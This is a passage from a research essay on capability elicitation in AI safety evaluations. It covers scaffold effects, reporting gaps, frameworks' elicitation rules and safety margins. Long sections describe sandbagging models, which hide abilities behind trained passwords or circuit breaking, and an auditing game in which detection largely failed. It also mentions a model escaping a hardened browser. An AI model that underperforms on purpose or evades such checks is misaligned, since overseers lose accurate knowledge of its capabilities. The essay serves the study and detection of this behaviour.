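A different model scores highest with each scaffold. GPT-5.5 leads with ReAct, Opus with the rater, and Gemini with the written plan. Two teams with different standard scaffolds could therefore disagree about which model is most capable, and each could repeat its own result by rerunning its tests.

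The largest gap Starace reports is 28 points, between Opus with ReAct and Opus with the rater. Its size depends on how one counts the attempts ended by a software fault, which affected 43 of the 258 attempts with the rater and none with ReAct. The gap is 28 points if those attempts are left out, 14 if they count as failures, and would have been 31 if all 43 had succeeded. (The table shows 29 because it also omits four attempts, three with the rater and one with ReAct, that failed for other reasons.) The fault appeared after the software had trimmed earlier web addresses from a long record, and long records may come from harder questions, so the true gap is probably somewhat below 28.

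A more serious problem is that the ReAct agent had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had web search and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effect of the scaffold's structure with the effect of its tools. Between the two planning scaffolds, which had identical tools, Opus's scores differ by less than 3 points, well within chance on 86 questions, while Haiku's score more than doubles with the rater.

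This changes the answer to one of the study's main questions. Starace predicted that scaffolds would matter less to more capable models, but concluded the opposite because Opus gained the most over ReAct on the harder questions. With the tools held equal, Haiku, the weakest model, was by far the most sensitive to the choice of scaffold, as the prediction implied. But Gemini scored 11 points higher with the written plan than with the rater, so a strong model can still be sensitive to that choice.

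Starace had also planned to run the models with reasoning switched on, but left it off because of the cost. Most people who use these models for hard tasks would switch it on. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan first may partly replace the missing reasoning. If so, some of the gaps would shrink with reasoning on, but these data don't show by how much.

The higher scores did not come from using more tokens. On the harder questions, ReAct agents made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 for the rater scaffold and 6 for the written plan. The ReAct agents also wrote the most text but recovered from tool errors less often. An evaluator who saw them run out of tokens might raise the budget when a different scaffold or different tools would have helped more.

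Starace expected a written plan to help most on questions that came with documents, because reading files takes several steps. Only one of ten comparisons supported this, and that advantage disappeared once Starace excluded the attempts with the software fault. The result doesn't disprove the idea, because there were only 16 such questions and some models already got all of the harder ones right with ReAct. Without this test, though, a team could easily have kept the plan for those questions because it sounds sensible.

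### Small effects on safety scores

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a much larger experiment, found that scaffolds usually made little difference. Gringras collected 62,808 runs from six models and analysed 60,112 of them. The questions tested social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy. A ReAct scaffold and a scaffold with a critic each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points compared with asking the model directly, which is within the 2-point margin Gringras had set in advance for calling two setups equivalent.

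These results are weak evidence about tests of dangerous capabilities such as hacking, where a model can't start a task without tools. The ReAct scaffold called the model again only if the model used a tool, which happened in about a quarter of the runs with usable records. In the rest, the model answered in a single response, much as it would have without a scaffold.

The one scaffold with a large average effect split each question into parts, gave the parts to separate copies of the model, and combined their answers. It lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points. Gringras attributed much of the drop to how the scaffold split multiple-choice questions. The copies usually didn't see the options, so they answered an open question instead. Changing the format alone from multiple-choice to open questions raised the safety score by about 5 points on the bias benchmark and 20 on the sycophancy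 benchmark, although Gringras also had to score the open answers by a different method.

Averages also hid large effects on individual models. On the same sycophancy questions, the splitting scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. An evaluator who tested only one of these models would have drawn a conclusion about the scaffold that was wrong for the other.

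Gringras also nearly reported an effect that did not exist. In a side test of commercial agent software, one program appeared to change factual recall scores by 48 points. Reading the answers alongside their scores revealed a bug in the code that extracted the answers. A team looking only at the totals might have adopted or rejected a scaffold because of that bug.

### What published evaluations leave out

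Other teams can correct a bad habit only if they know about it, and most publications leave out the relevant settings. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that report results on their benchmarks, including developers' announcements, leaderboards and research papers. Of these, 42 gave no token budget, and 28 did not say how many answers a model could submit. Two of the AI Security Institute's own reports from 2024 were among those that gave no token budget.

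In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found even larger gaps in academic research. They used a language model to extract details from 18,574 papers that tested AI in fields such as medicine, law and education. Of 1,044 abstracts about models that can reason before answering, 23 (2.2 percent) stated whether reasoning was on. Full papers are a fairer test because abstracts are short, but only 111 of 524 (21.2 percent) gave this information. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6 percent stated whether the model had any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2 percent) reported every applicable setting, though the share rose from 0.6 percent in 2023 to 3.0 percent in 2026.

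By comparison, 72 percent of the full papers described how they prompted the model. Authors apparently treat the prompt as part of the method and the tools, reasoning mode and token budget as background. A team reproducing a published setup will copy the prompt but have to guess the other settings, any of which may have affected the score more.

Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how such shortfalls could compound. If nine settings each let the model show 90 percent of what it could do, and their effects multiply, the model shows only 0.9⁹, or about 39 percent, of its capability. This figure is more a warning than an estimate, because the settings interact and a good choice of one can make up for a poor choice of another. The audit also can't show that any particular paper reached a wrong conclusion, and few of the papers tested dangerous capabilities.

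### Two scores for one model

Even with full reporting, someone must still choose which score to use. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games with the standard software and 100 percent with software adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, had a similar gap. It scored 62.7 percent with the standard software, which keeps only the notes the model selects to carry forward, and 99.9 percent with the software that preserves its reasoning. According to ARC Prize, the second setup also cost less to run, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

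OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher figure. That score came from combining a strong model with software that doesn't discard the model's work. When OpenAI made similar changes for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, that model reached only 38.3 percent on the public games, so the software can't supply the ability by itself. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, therefore goes too far in crediting only the harness (the software around a model).

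The higher score is the better guide for a decision about danger. The adapted software gives the model no answers and costs less to run, so a capable misuser would have good reason to choose something like it. The result also came from games that ARC Prize does not publish, so probably no one had tuned the software to them. If this were a hacking test with a threshold of 90 percent, a developer that ran only the standard software would have wrongly concluded that both versions of the model fell below it.

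The lower score measures how well a model does with the same minimal interface as every other model. That is useful for comparing models, but a common interface still favors some models over others. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the interface deletes that reasoning than a model that writes good notes does. To find out whether a ranking reflects the models or the interface, evaluators would need to run each model with both the common interface and the best one available for that model.

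## Models with a capability hidden on purpose

Evaluators can't tell how far a score falls short of a model's best. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) explains why by distinguishing between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it performs well with the evaluator's prompt. It possesses the capability if it would perform well with some reasonable prompt, one that doesn't supply the ability itself. For translating single words, a prompt telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one containing a French–English dictionary is not. To show that a model lacks a capability, evaluators would have to show that every reasonable prompt fails.

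This also makes elicitation methods hard to grade. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding an ability themselves and then trying to recover it.

### How the lock works

A password-locked model performs well only when its prompt contains a particular string. To make one, researchers train a strong model on two sets of examples. In one set the prompts contain the password and the answers are good. In the other the password is missing and the answers come from a much weaker model. The strong model learns to imitate the weak one unless it sees the password. The researchers can measure the ceiling by supplying the password, and then grade any method that doesn't use it:

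share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a locked model scores 20 percent without the password and 60 percent with it, an elicitation method that raises the locked score to 50 percent has recovered three quarters of the hidden ability.

The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which could pass for an ordinary prompting tip. Four fifths of the examples with weak answers included a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", to keep other sentences from unlocking the model.

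### What a few demonstrations recover

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with about 7 billion parameters on programming, mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In the programming task, a DeepSeek model imitated the much weaker Pythia-1B. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers to prompts without the password.

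On tasks with long answers, training on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer carries little information. Training on one subject usually unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password.

The locked models stayed below their ceiling when the researchers used demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, no matter how many they used. This matters for real evaluations because people may be unable to write good demonstrations of an ability that exceeds their own. Greenblatt and colleagues mention that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

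When evaluators can recognise a good answer but not write one, they can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own better answers. In one version, the locked model answered 640 problems, the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden programming ability. It did worse in mathematics when the model was imitating Pythia-1B, which solves so few problems that there were few correct answers to reward. Staddon and Simmelhag likewise argued, about pigeons, that a reward can only select among things the animal already does.

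In one control, fine-tuning on the weak model's answers surprisingly also raised scores slightly on two of the four tasks. The effect was far smaller than that of good demonstrations, but it means a small gain after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the content of the demonstrations helped.

### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

Greenblatt and colleagues had not tried to make their models resist clever prompts, so they tested only training methods. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared training, prompting and activation steering, which pushes a model towards a behaviour by adding a calculated pattern to its internal activity as it runs. The study used ordinary password-locked models and a tougher kind made by circuit breaking, a form of training that changes both the model's internal activity and its answers when the password is missing.

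On multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering did not. On programming problems, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. A team that checked its prompts only on multiple-choice questions would have had good evidence that prompting was enough, but would have been wrong to assume the same for programming.

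*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested more methods on the Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues made. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Instruct" models have had extra training to follow instructions. A prefill is an opening phrase that commits the model to giving the correct answer.

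| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five worked examples | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Attention-head method | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

Prefills and worked examples did equally well on the two password-locked models, so a team could reasonably have chosen either. On the circuit-broken base model, a team that chose worked examples would have scored 34 points lower than one that chose prefills. Because the comparison omits the scores with the password, readers can rank the methods but can't tell what share of the ability each one recovered.

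Fine-tuning did badly on the password-locked models, which seems to contradict the earlier results. The likely reason is that Niyigaba and colleagues used fewer demonstrations. They used four in their main comparison and apparently here too, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. The results also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 17 points across five fine-tuning runs on the locked base model. An evaluator's report of having tried fine-tuning is therefore not very informative unless it includes the number of examples and runs.

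The attention-head method uses attention heads, the model components that carry information between tokens. Niyigaba and colleagues measured which heads tend to vary together. When a model was underperforming on purpose, heads that normally worked as a group became less connected. They switched off the heads that had lost the most connections and, in the version shown in the table, then trained small adjustments to them.

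They also tested models whose instructions made them underperform. Mistral-24B scored 24 percent on MMLU under such instructions and 53 percent with the selected heads switched off. Switching off the same number of random heads left it at 22 percent, so the choice of heads mattered. Few popular prompting tips have been tested against a control this good. But the method requires access to the model's internals, and it isn't independent of prompting, because it used a prefill to find the heads in the password-locked models.

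Worked examples had opposite effects on two of these models. They raised Qwen3-32B's MMLU score from 27 to 73 percent, but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24 to 16. Guessing would give 25 percent, so Mistral's low score suggests that it could identify many of the correct answers and was avoiding them, but this sign is absent when a model imitates a weaker one.

### A team that was confident and wrong

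These experiments tested elicitation methods, but researchers can also use a known ceiling to test the people who apply them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams over detecting sandbagging, which is when a model conceals its capabilities during a test. The red team prepared five models, two of them password-locked. The blue team, of three or four people, had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tasks.

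In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one model correctly. Coin tosses would do that badly or worse about one time in five, so the result is not evidence of skill, but it doesn't prove the team did worse than chance either. The team put the probability of sandbagging above 90 percent for all three harmless models. It also wrote that Cedar was "the only model that should be deployed", although Cedar was sandbagging on most of the tasks. The scoring rules rewarded strong claims, so the team was probably less confident than it stated.

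Most of the mistakes came from prompting. The blue team tried worked examples and 16 system prompts, including Bible verses, and treated unusually large gains as a sign of hidden ability. But unrelated prompts also raised the harmless models' scores, often by as much or more. Different models responded to different prompts, so comparing them with a trusted reference model was misleading, and the team had too many combinations to run each one often enough. The team did correctly flag the other locked model, Oak, after a prompt raised its hacking score by 8 points, a result that on its own would have made the method look sound.

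An easier practice round may have encouraged this reliance on prompts and transcripts. In that round, the blue team identified one of two sandbagging models by reading transcripts, gained some suspicion of the other through prompting, and made no false accusations. In the real game, the red team trained its models to copy a weaker model's mistakes, which made transcripts much less useful for detecting sandbagging. Probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception, worked better and gave consistently high readings for Cedar. But they also gave false alarms on other models, and the blue team didn't trust them and largely set them aside.

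Oak's password was two-space indentation in the description of its tools. The model performed normally with it and underperformed with the usual four spaces. A team whose software always used four spaces could have rerun the test many times without seeing the hidden ability.

In the second phase, the blue team could fine-tune the models on a successful transcript from a stronger model. This exposed Cedar and helped clear a harmless model, but the team ran out of time before training Oak on the hacking tasks. Training on other tasks did not change Oak's hacking score, so the team wrongly withdrew its accusation and finished with two correct answers out of five. Later tests showed that one hacking demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

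The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points. Fine-tuning raised it almost three times as much, so it must have done more than recover the hidden ability, either by teaching Oak something or by improving how it used its tools. That is over-elicitation if the question is what people could get from the model by prompting, but not if they could fine-tune it themselves. Tic-tac-toe is a clearer case of over-elicitation. Several models reached almost 100 percent after one demonstration because the opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the winning moves. The blue team also kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the evaluation. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate ability (the winner's curse), which may explain part of the 10-point gains the team saw in harmless models.

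Fine-tuning is still the best safeguard against under-elicitation in these studies, but outside testers often lack the access it requires, according to the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*. When they can only prompt a model, a low score is weak evidence that it lacks an ability.

### Whether a planted failure resembles a natural one

Researchers trained these models to fail, so the results may not apply to most elicitation failures, which happen because nobody has found the right prompt or tool. A locked model has seen good answers during training and learned a simple rule for when to give them. An ability that nobody trained into a model so directly may be harder to bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues accept that their results are weaker evidence about ordinary failures than about deliberate hiding.

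*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the way researchers install a trait in a model strongly affects how well methods for examining the model's internals can find the trait. Steering is one of the methods the paper tests, so steering may have failed in Hofstätter and colleagues' experiment partly because of how they built their locks.

Greenblatt and colleagues had added their locks to finished models, which might have made the locks unusually shallow. To check, they used a toy task to compare such models with small ones that had learned the lock from the start of training. The models that had learned it from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but still not many. This helps answer the worry, but both kinds of model had still seen good answers.

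The best reply is that a locked model sets a minimum standard. Roger (2023) argues in *Password-locked models* that if a method can't reveal an ability known to be present in a locked model, a sufficiently capable deceptive model could fool it too, though success with a locked model doesn't guarantee success with a deceptive one. This reply works well for deliberate hiding but less well for ordinary prompting failures, because the lock is designed to make prompts fail, and a prompt that can't open it may still work on a normal model.

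For ordinary failures, evaluators could use older models whose scores later rose a lot. For example, a new team could test GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2 without seeing the methods or results of Project Naptime, the scaffold that raised its score. Few such cases are known, and the best score so far is only a lower bound on the highest score the model could reach.

### Testing evaluators without warning

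METR's guidelines mention password-locked models as an optional check on an elicitation procedure. Roger suggests also sometimes giving one to an evaluation team to see whether the team estimates its capabilities correctly. The blue team in the auditing game knew that some of its models might be hiding something. An unannounced test would show what a team does in a routine evaluation, when it expects a low score to mean a weak model.

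The auditing game's rules could be a starting point. Someone outside the team would lock a model and confirm that the password raises its score by at least 10 points on 100 samples, a statistically significant amount, without helping with the task. They would then add the locked model to the queue under an ordinary name, alongside unlocked decoys that had lost no more than five points in preparation. The team would follow its usual procedure and report a score and its confidence. The results on the locked model would reveal under-elicitation, and those on the decoys would show whether the team also reports hidden ability in models that aren't locked.

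The locked model has to be convincing. A team that normally tests the newest models may recognise an old open one, so a developer would probably have to lock a current model. Fine-tuning can also damage the skills the test measures. In the auditing game, fine-tuning lowered two harmless models' scores on the hacking tasks by about 10 points, and the red team had to leave those results out.

One success would say little about the team's reliability. If its procedure misses a fraction q of hidden abilities, its chance of passing n independent tests is

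(1 − q)ⁿ

A team that misses one in five hidden capabilities would still pass five tests in a row about a third of the time. Bringing that chance below 5 percent would require 14 straight passes, or about 670 person-hours at the auditing game's average of 48 per model. Taylor and Bloom say that their game's ten models and one blue team were too few to estimate detection rates.

Blind tests could also measure superstition directly. Two groups of evaluators could receive the same locked models, with one group using the team's standard prompt and the other using a plain prompt. If both groups recovered the same share of the hidden ability across enough models, the extra lines in the standard prompt would not be helping on those tasks.

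The queue could also contain the same model twice under different names. The auditing game came close to this with a harmless model called Yew, which was a copy of the blue team's trusted reference model, padded with layers that did nothing. The team knew the reference model was harmless but estimated a 95 percent chance that Yew was sandbagging, partly because it expected a larger model to do better.

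## What safety frameworks and the UK checklist require of elicitation

An evaluation team is more likely to test its own habits if a rule or a reviewer requires it to. Suppose a developer starts every prompt with the sentence about the world-class security expert, which came with last year's template, and has never run the tests without it. The developer could still follow nearly all the rules on elicitation that governments and AI companies now publish.

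### The British checklist

The AI Security Institute wrote its protocol to make elicitation experiments comparable across its teams. Researchers should choose a suitable baseline, run a pilot study and guard against data leakage, where information about the test tasks reaches whoever is tuning the prompts. They should also report failed techniques as well as successful ones, so that colleagues don't repeat the work. The checklist also covers fixing egregious failures and trying every prompt technique that might help, including chain-of-thought reasoning.

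Whether the team would keep the security-expert sentence depends on the baseline. Comparing against a bare prompt would show whether the whole template helps, though not whether that sentence does. If the baseline is the usual template, the sentence is in both prompts, so the comparison can't measure its effect. The institute's summary of the checklist doesn't specify the baseline or mention ablations. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an earlier post by the AI Security Institute, uses "baseline" to mean the performance of people or of other leading models, and comparing a model with those can't show that a line in its prompt is useless.

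A pilot study is useful for finding broken software but is a poor way to choose between prompts. With ten tasks per prompt, a technique that raises the success rate from 40 to 50 percent will look no better than the old prompt about four times in ten. Researchers should therefore report the number of attempts with any negative result, or colleagues may wrongly rule the technique out.

The advice to exhaust prompt techniques is safe only if evaluators also follow the rule against leakage. If they picked the best of 30 equally good prompts on 40 tasks and reported its score on those same tasks, the score would be about 16 points too high. The institute uses different tasks for elicitation and for the final test.

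It also approves its experiments and a draft of the report before it gets access to a new model, a practice known as preregistration. The plan covers how researchers will approach elicitation but leaves out the final prompts and settings. Researchers need that freedom because nobody knows in advance what will work on a new model, but it also means a prompt may do well by chance. A team could keep the freedom and still commit in advance to one comparison, such as its final prompt against a plain one, with a fixed number of attempts.

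The institute calls elicitation part science and part craft, and treats its more intuitive parts as "evolving norms" that its researchers develop together. It does so with good reason, since a fixed rule about wording would soon be out of date, as "think step by step" shows. But researchers pass norms on by example, and the experiment by Benvenuti and colleagues suggests that people can keep copying an action after it has lost its purpose. Intuition is a good source of ideas for prompts, because a bad idea wastes only a trial. It is much less reliable for deciding which prompts to keep, because people can mistake one or two good scores for proof.

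### International guidance on splitting the tasks

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union. It is for outside evaluators, many of them new to the work. It covers automatically graded question sets rather than agents, although the network thinks many of the practices it describes apply to both.

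The network recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for trying things out by hand, 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent for the reported result. It calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

This division works well only for large tests. A set of 500 questions leaves 100 to 150 for the final result, with a standard error of 4 to 5 points if the model gets 40 percent right. A set of 40 tasks leaves only 8 to 12, and the standard error rises to 14 to 17 points, so a score of 40 percent could fit almost any decision. The network acknowledges that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of each set matters more. A team with 40 expensive hacking tasks might do better to tune its prompts on a public benchmark and save all 40 for the final result, though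 prompts that suit the benchmark may not suit the tasks.

Evaluators should also record every change to a prompt, the reason for it and its effect, along with the settings they discarded. This is close to a rule against superstition, but the developer with the inherited sentence has nothing to record, because the sentence never changed. A log entry reading "added security-expert line, 16 to 19 out of 40, kept" would also satisfy the rule, even though the gain is less than one standard error. To catch inherited lines, evaluators would have to start the log from an empty prompt and record every line of the template as a change.

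The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests detecting a faulty copy of a model by checking that results on the small exploratory set roughly match the developer's published scores. Five questions are too few for this, because a model whose true score had dropped from 80 to 60 percent would still get at least four right a third of the time. A match is also weak evidence of good elicitation if the developer and the outside evaluator use the same template.

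### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI still based its September 2026 decisions on version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would extend the framework to cover more of the training process.

OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI aims to measure all the capability that the attacker in its threat model could elicit from a model. Its evaluators use the most capable settings, the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the evaluators should also fine-tune the model, because anyone with the weights could retrain it.

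The rule about refusals is good because it calls for a different version of the model instead of a prompt meant to stop it from refusing. Salinas and Morstatter found that such prompts can badly damage a model's answers. An outside team can follow the rule only if the developer cooperates, so the AI Security Institute asks companies for a version without safety training and for the ability to fine-tune.

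The developer with the untested sentence would probably comply. It could use the best scaffold and a version of the model that doesn't refuse without knowing what the sentence does. OpenAI's rules for measuring capabilities don't call for ablations or for separate tuning and test tasks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the same version of the framework, also notes that it doesn't describe the evaluations in detail.

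OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds and techniques keep improving. This sensibly guards against under-elicitation, but if a prompt scored highest only by luck, its score isn't a lower bound on the model's capability.

Under-elicitation is a more serious risk than score inflation because evaluators follow up on high scores but may not follow up on low ones. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The company's safety advisers may recommend no further action if the model stays below those scores, and can ask experts to investigate more closely if it exceeds them. The AI Security Institute similarly follows up worrying or surprising results from quick tests with slower, more thorough ones.

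Suppose the trigger is 50 percent on 40 tasks, and a model would solve 55 percent of such tasks with a good prompt. It will miss the trigger by chance about 21 percent of the time. If a line in the template lowers its true rate to 45 percent, it will miss about 68 percent of the time. Adding a second prompt at the automated stage would reduce this risk with little extra work.

### Anthropic's policy and the European code

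The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July relies more on argument than on fixed tests. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it publishes Risk Reports every three to six months with its evaluation results and reasoning, and promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk. Its rules for these reports don't specify how skilled an attacker evaluators should imitate or how they should check their prompts, so they would also allow the untested sentence.

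A reviewer might still object to it. Anthropic asks its own staff to look for weaknesses in the methods behind each report, and outside reviewers must understand how evaluations can mislead. But outside review is compulsory only in some cases, mainly when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its prompts worked.

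Elicitation can also distort a threshold that has no single test score. Anthropic considers AI research dramatically accelerated if overall progress in AI capabilities doubles, or if it expects this to happen, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computation and algorithms three times as efficient, which together count as a ninefold increase in effective training. A year at double speed would bring

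9 × 9 = 81 times

Suppose a team tested last year's models with poor elicitation and this year's with methods worth a ninefold increase in training computation, which is within the range that the AI Security Institute cites. Progress over a normal year would then appear twice as fast as it was. A token limit that holds back only the newest models could just as easily hide a real doubling of the pace. To measure the pace of progress, a team has to retest older models with its current methods. It doesn't need to know which line of the prompt helps, provided the methods suit both generations about equally well.

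The developer may find the European Union's code of practice harder to satisfy. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A prompt with a useless sentence can meet the reproducibility requirement because it gives much the same score every time. External validity means that results carry over to real conditions, where attackers will write their own prompts.

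Internal validity usually means that a result reflects what the test is supposed to measure and not a flaw in its design. A regulator could argue that a developer hasn't shown this if it doesn't know what a sentence in its own prompt does. The developer might answer that it never claimed the sentence helped, only that the model reached a certain score. That answer is fair when the developer is reporting a high score on new tasks, but weak when it is claiming that the model lacks a dangerous ability, because the sentence may have held the model back.

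In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit the European code and California's AI law. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra

In *Path to Astra* (2026), a post published shortly before the model came out, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its first Critical rating for hacking. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote far fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

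The new test was a good precaution against over-elicitation. It is small, with a standard error of 11 points for a model that solves half the tasks, but it can detect the kind of large difference OpenAI describes. OpenAI also made clear that the results came from a version with special access for security work, not the one most customers would get. This matters because Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, and a capability test on a model that refuses so often would mostly measure refusals.

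OpenAI's written account doesn't give the prompts, the scaffold, the token limit or the number of attempts per flaw, and it mentions no ablations. If OpenAI had concluded that Astra was below the threshold, readers would have needed all of these details to judge whether the company had tried hard enough. They matter less for the conclusion it did reach, because a working attack shows that the model can produce one, however the prompt was worded. In another assessment, for example, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

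The missing prompts do matter for the Critical rating, because they would show how much the experts guided Astra. A model can reach that level by developing attacks "without human intervention", or by carrying them out when given only a high-level goal. Experts led the assessments of the browser and of an operating system. If they gave Astra a goal and left it alone, the results fit the definition well. If they suggested where to look, the results partly reflect the experts' skill.

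The o1 system card was more informative on this point than the Astra post because it described the model's performance with both METR's simple scaffold and the adapted one. OpenAI (2026) keeps a dated list of changes in the system card for GPT-6 Astra. In an entry for September 22, it reports that it updated some alignment evaluations and added the model's results on the new versions. A similar list of elicitation settings would help readers tell whether a score changed because of the model or because of the prompt.

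Developers have good reasons to keep some of this secret. A prompt that brings out a dangerous ability could help someone misuse the model, and Anthropic lists public safety among its grounds for removing material from Risk Reports. But a developer could keep its best prompt secret and still publish its token limit, the number of attempts, the number of prompts it tried and the score with a plain prompt.

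### Whether checklists preserve bad habits

Evaluators often work under time pressure. The AI Security Institute expects its quickest tests to take a few days, and a tired evaluator may well stop at the first prompt that seems to work. A written list makes this less likely and gives new evaluators a much better start than trial and error. Zollo's study of bank mergers suggests that organisations learn better from experience when they discuss it and write it down.

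The drawback of a checklist is that items are easier to add than to remove. Nobody gets into trouble for an unnecessary step, but someone who deletes a step may have to explain a missed danger. The AI Security Institute lists chain-of-thought reasoning among the techniques to exhaust. Pushkin and colleagues found that the technique helps some models a lot, but that worked examples, one form of it, can lower the scores of others. Evaluators can safely try chain-of-thought prompting if they compare the results, but leaving it in the template just to satisfy the checklist might lower a model's score.

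Checklists also draw on one another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science refers readers to the British protocol for details on dividing the tasks, so the two documents don't independently support that advice. This hardly matters, because the case for separate test tasks is statistical and would hold even if only one institute recommended it. Advice about wording does need independent support, because it depends on experience with particular models.

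This suggests that rules about separating tasks, counting attempts and reporting errors can stay on a list indefinitely, but advice about prompts and scaffolds should be listed with the model it worked on, the size of the gain, the number of attempts and a date. Evaluators should drop that advice if nobody has confirmed it on a recent model.

Requiring one run with a plain prompt for every new model is much easier to justify than requiring an ablation of every line of the template, which would go too far. Each ablation can take hundreds of attempts, and a team with a week to spare will usually learn more from trying a second scaffold. A plain-prompt run tests the whole template at once. It is also another attempt at elicitation, because if the plain prompt does clearly better on the tuning tasks, the team has found a better prompt.

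### How large a safety margin should be

Developers can also allow for capabilities that their elicitation may have missed. OpenAI says it incorporates this uncertainty into its assessments but doesn't say how large an allowance it makes. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, one option in OpenAI's framework is to assume a "conservative upper bound" on what the model can do. A May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its existing protections if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Applying either phrase requires knowing how much the model's score could rise with further elicitation.

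A simple version of the rule is to treat a model as above the threshold if

s + g + 1.64 × e ≥ T

where s is the score on new tasks, g is the expected gain from further elicitation, e is the combined standard error of s and g, and T is the threshold. The multiplier of 1.64 limits the chance of wrongly placing a model below the threshold to about 5 percent.

Suppose a model solves 30 percent of 40 tasks and the threshold is 50 percent. The standard error of the score is 7.2 points, so allowing for sampling error alone raises the total to about 42 percent. That leaves 8 points for g, the amount better elicitation could add. If the team is sure that g is 5 points, the model stays below the threshold. If g could be 15 points, the model counts as above it. The decision depends on g, which the team can't estimate by running the same prompt more often.

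Published cases are a poor source for the margin g. Project Naptime added 66 points to GPT-4 Turbo's score on CyberSecEval 2. If g were that large, even a model that solved nothing would be placed above a 50 percent threshold. The case became well known because the gain was so large, and most evaluations presumably leave less room for improvement. But a margin of 10 points, chosen because it sounds cautious, would have been far too small in this case.

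A team can estimate g better by checking how much other people later improved on its earlier scores with the same models. Suppose it measures 30 percent on a new model, and five earlier results turned out to be 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 points too low. The average gain is 4 points and the gains hardly vary, which justifies a small margin. The total for the new model comes to about 46, below the threshold. If the earlier results were instead 2, 4, 6, 10 and 28 points too low, the average gain is 10 points and the next gain is much harder to predict, so the margin must be larger. The total is then about 62, and the team should treat the model as dangerous.

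The later scores have to come from people with different habits, because a team that reruns its old tests with the same harmful line in the prompt will find no gains and conclude that it needs hardly any margin. Blind tests with password-locked models would also estimate g, at least for abilities that a model hides. The estimate also has to cover the period until the next evaluation, because outsiders keep improving their scaffolds after a model's release. If they typically add 2 points a month, a team that tests every six months needs another 12 points of margin.

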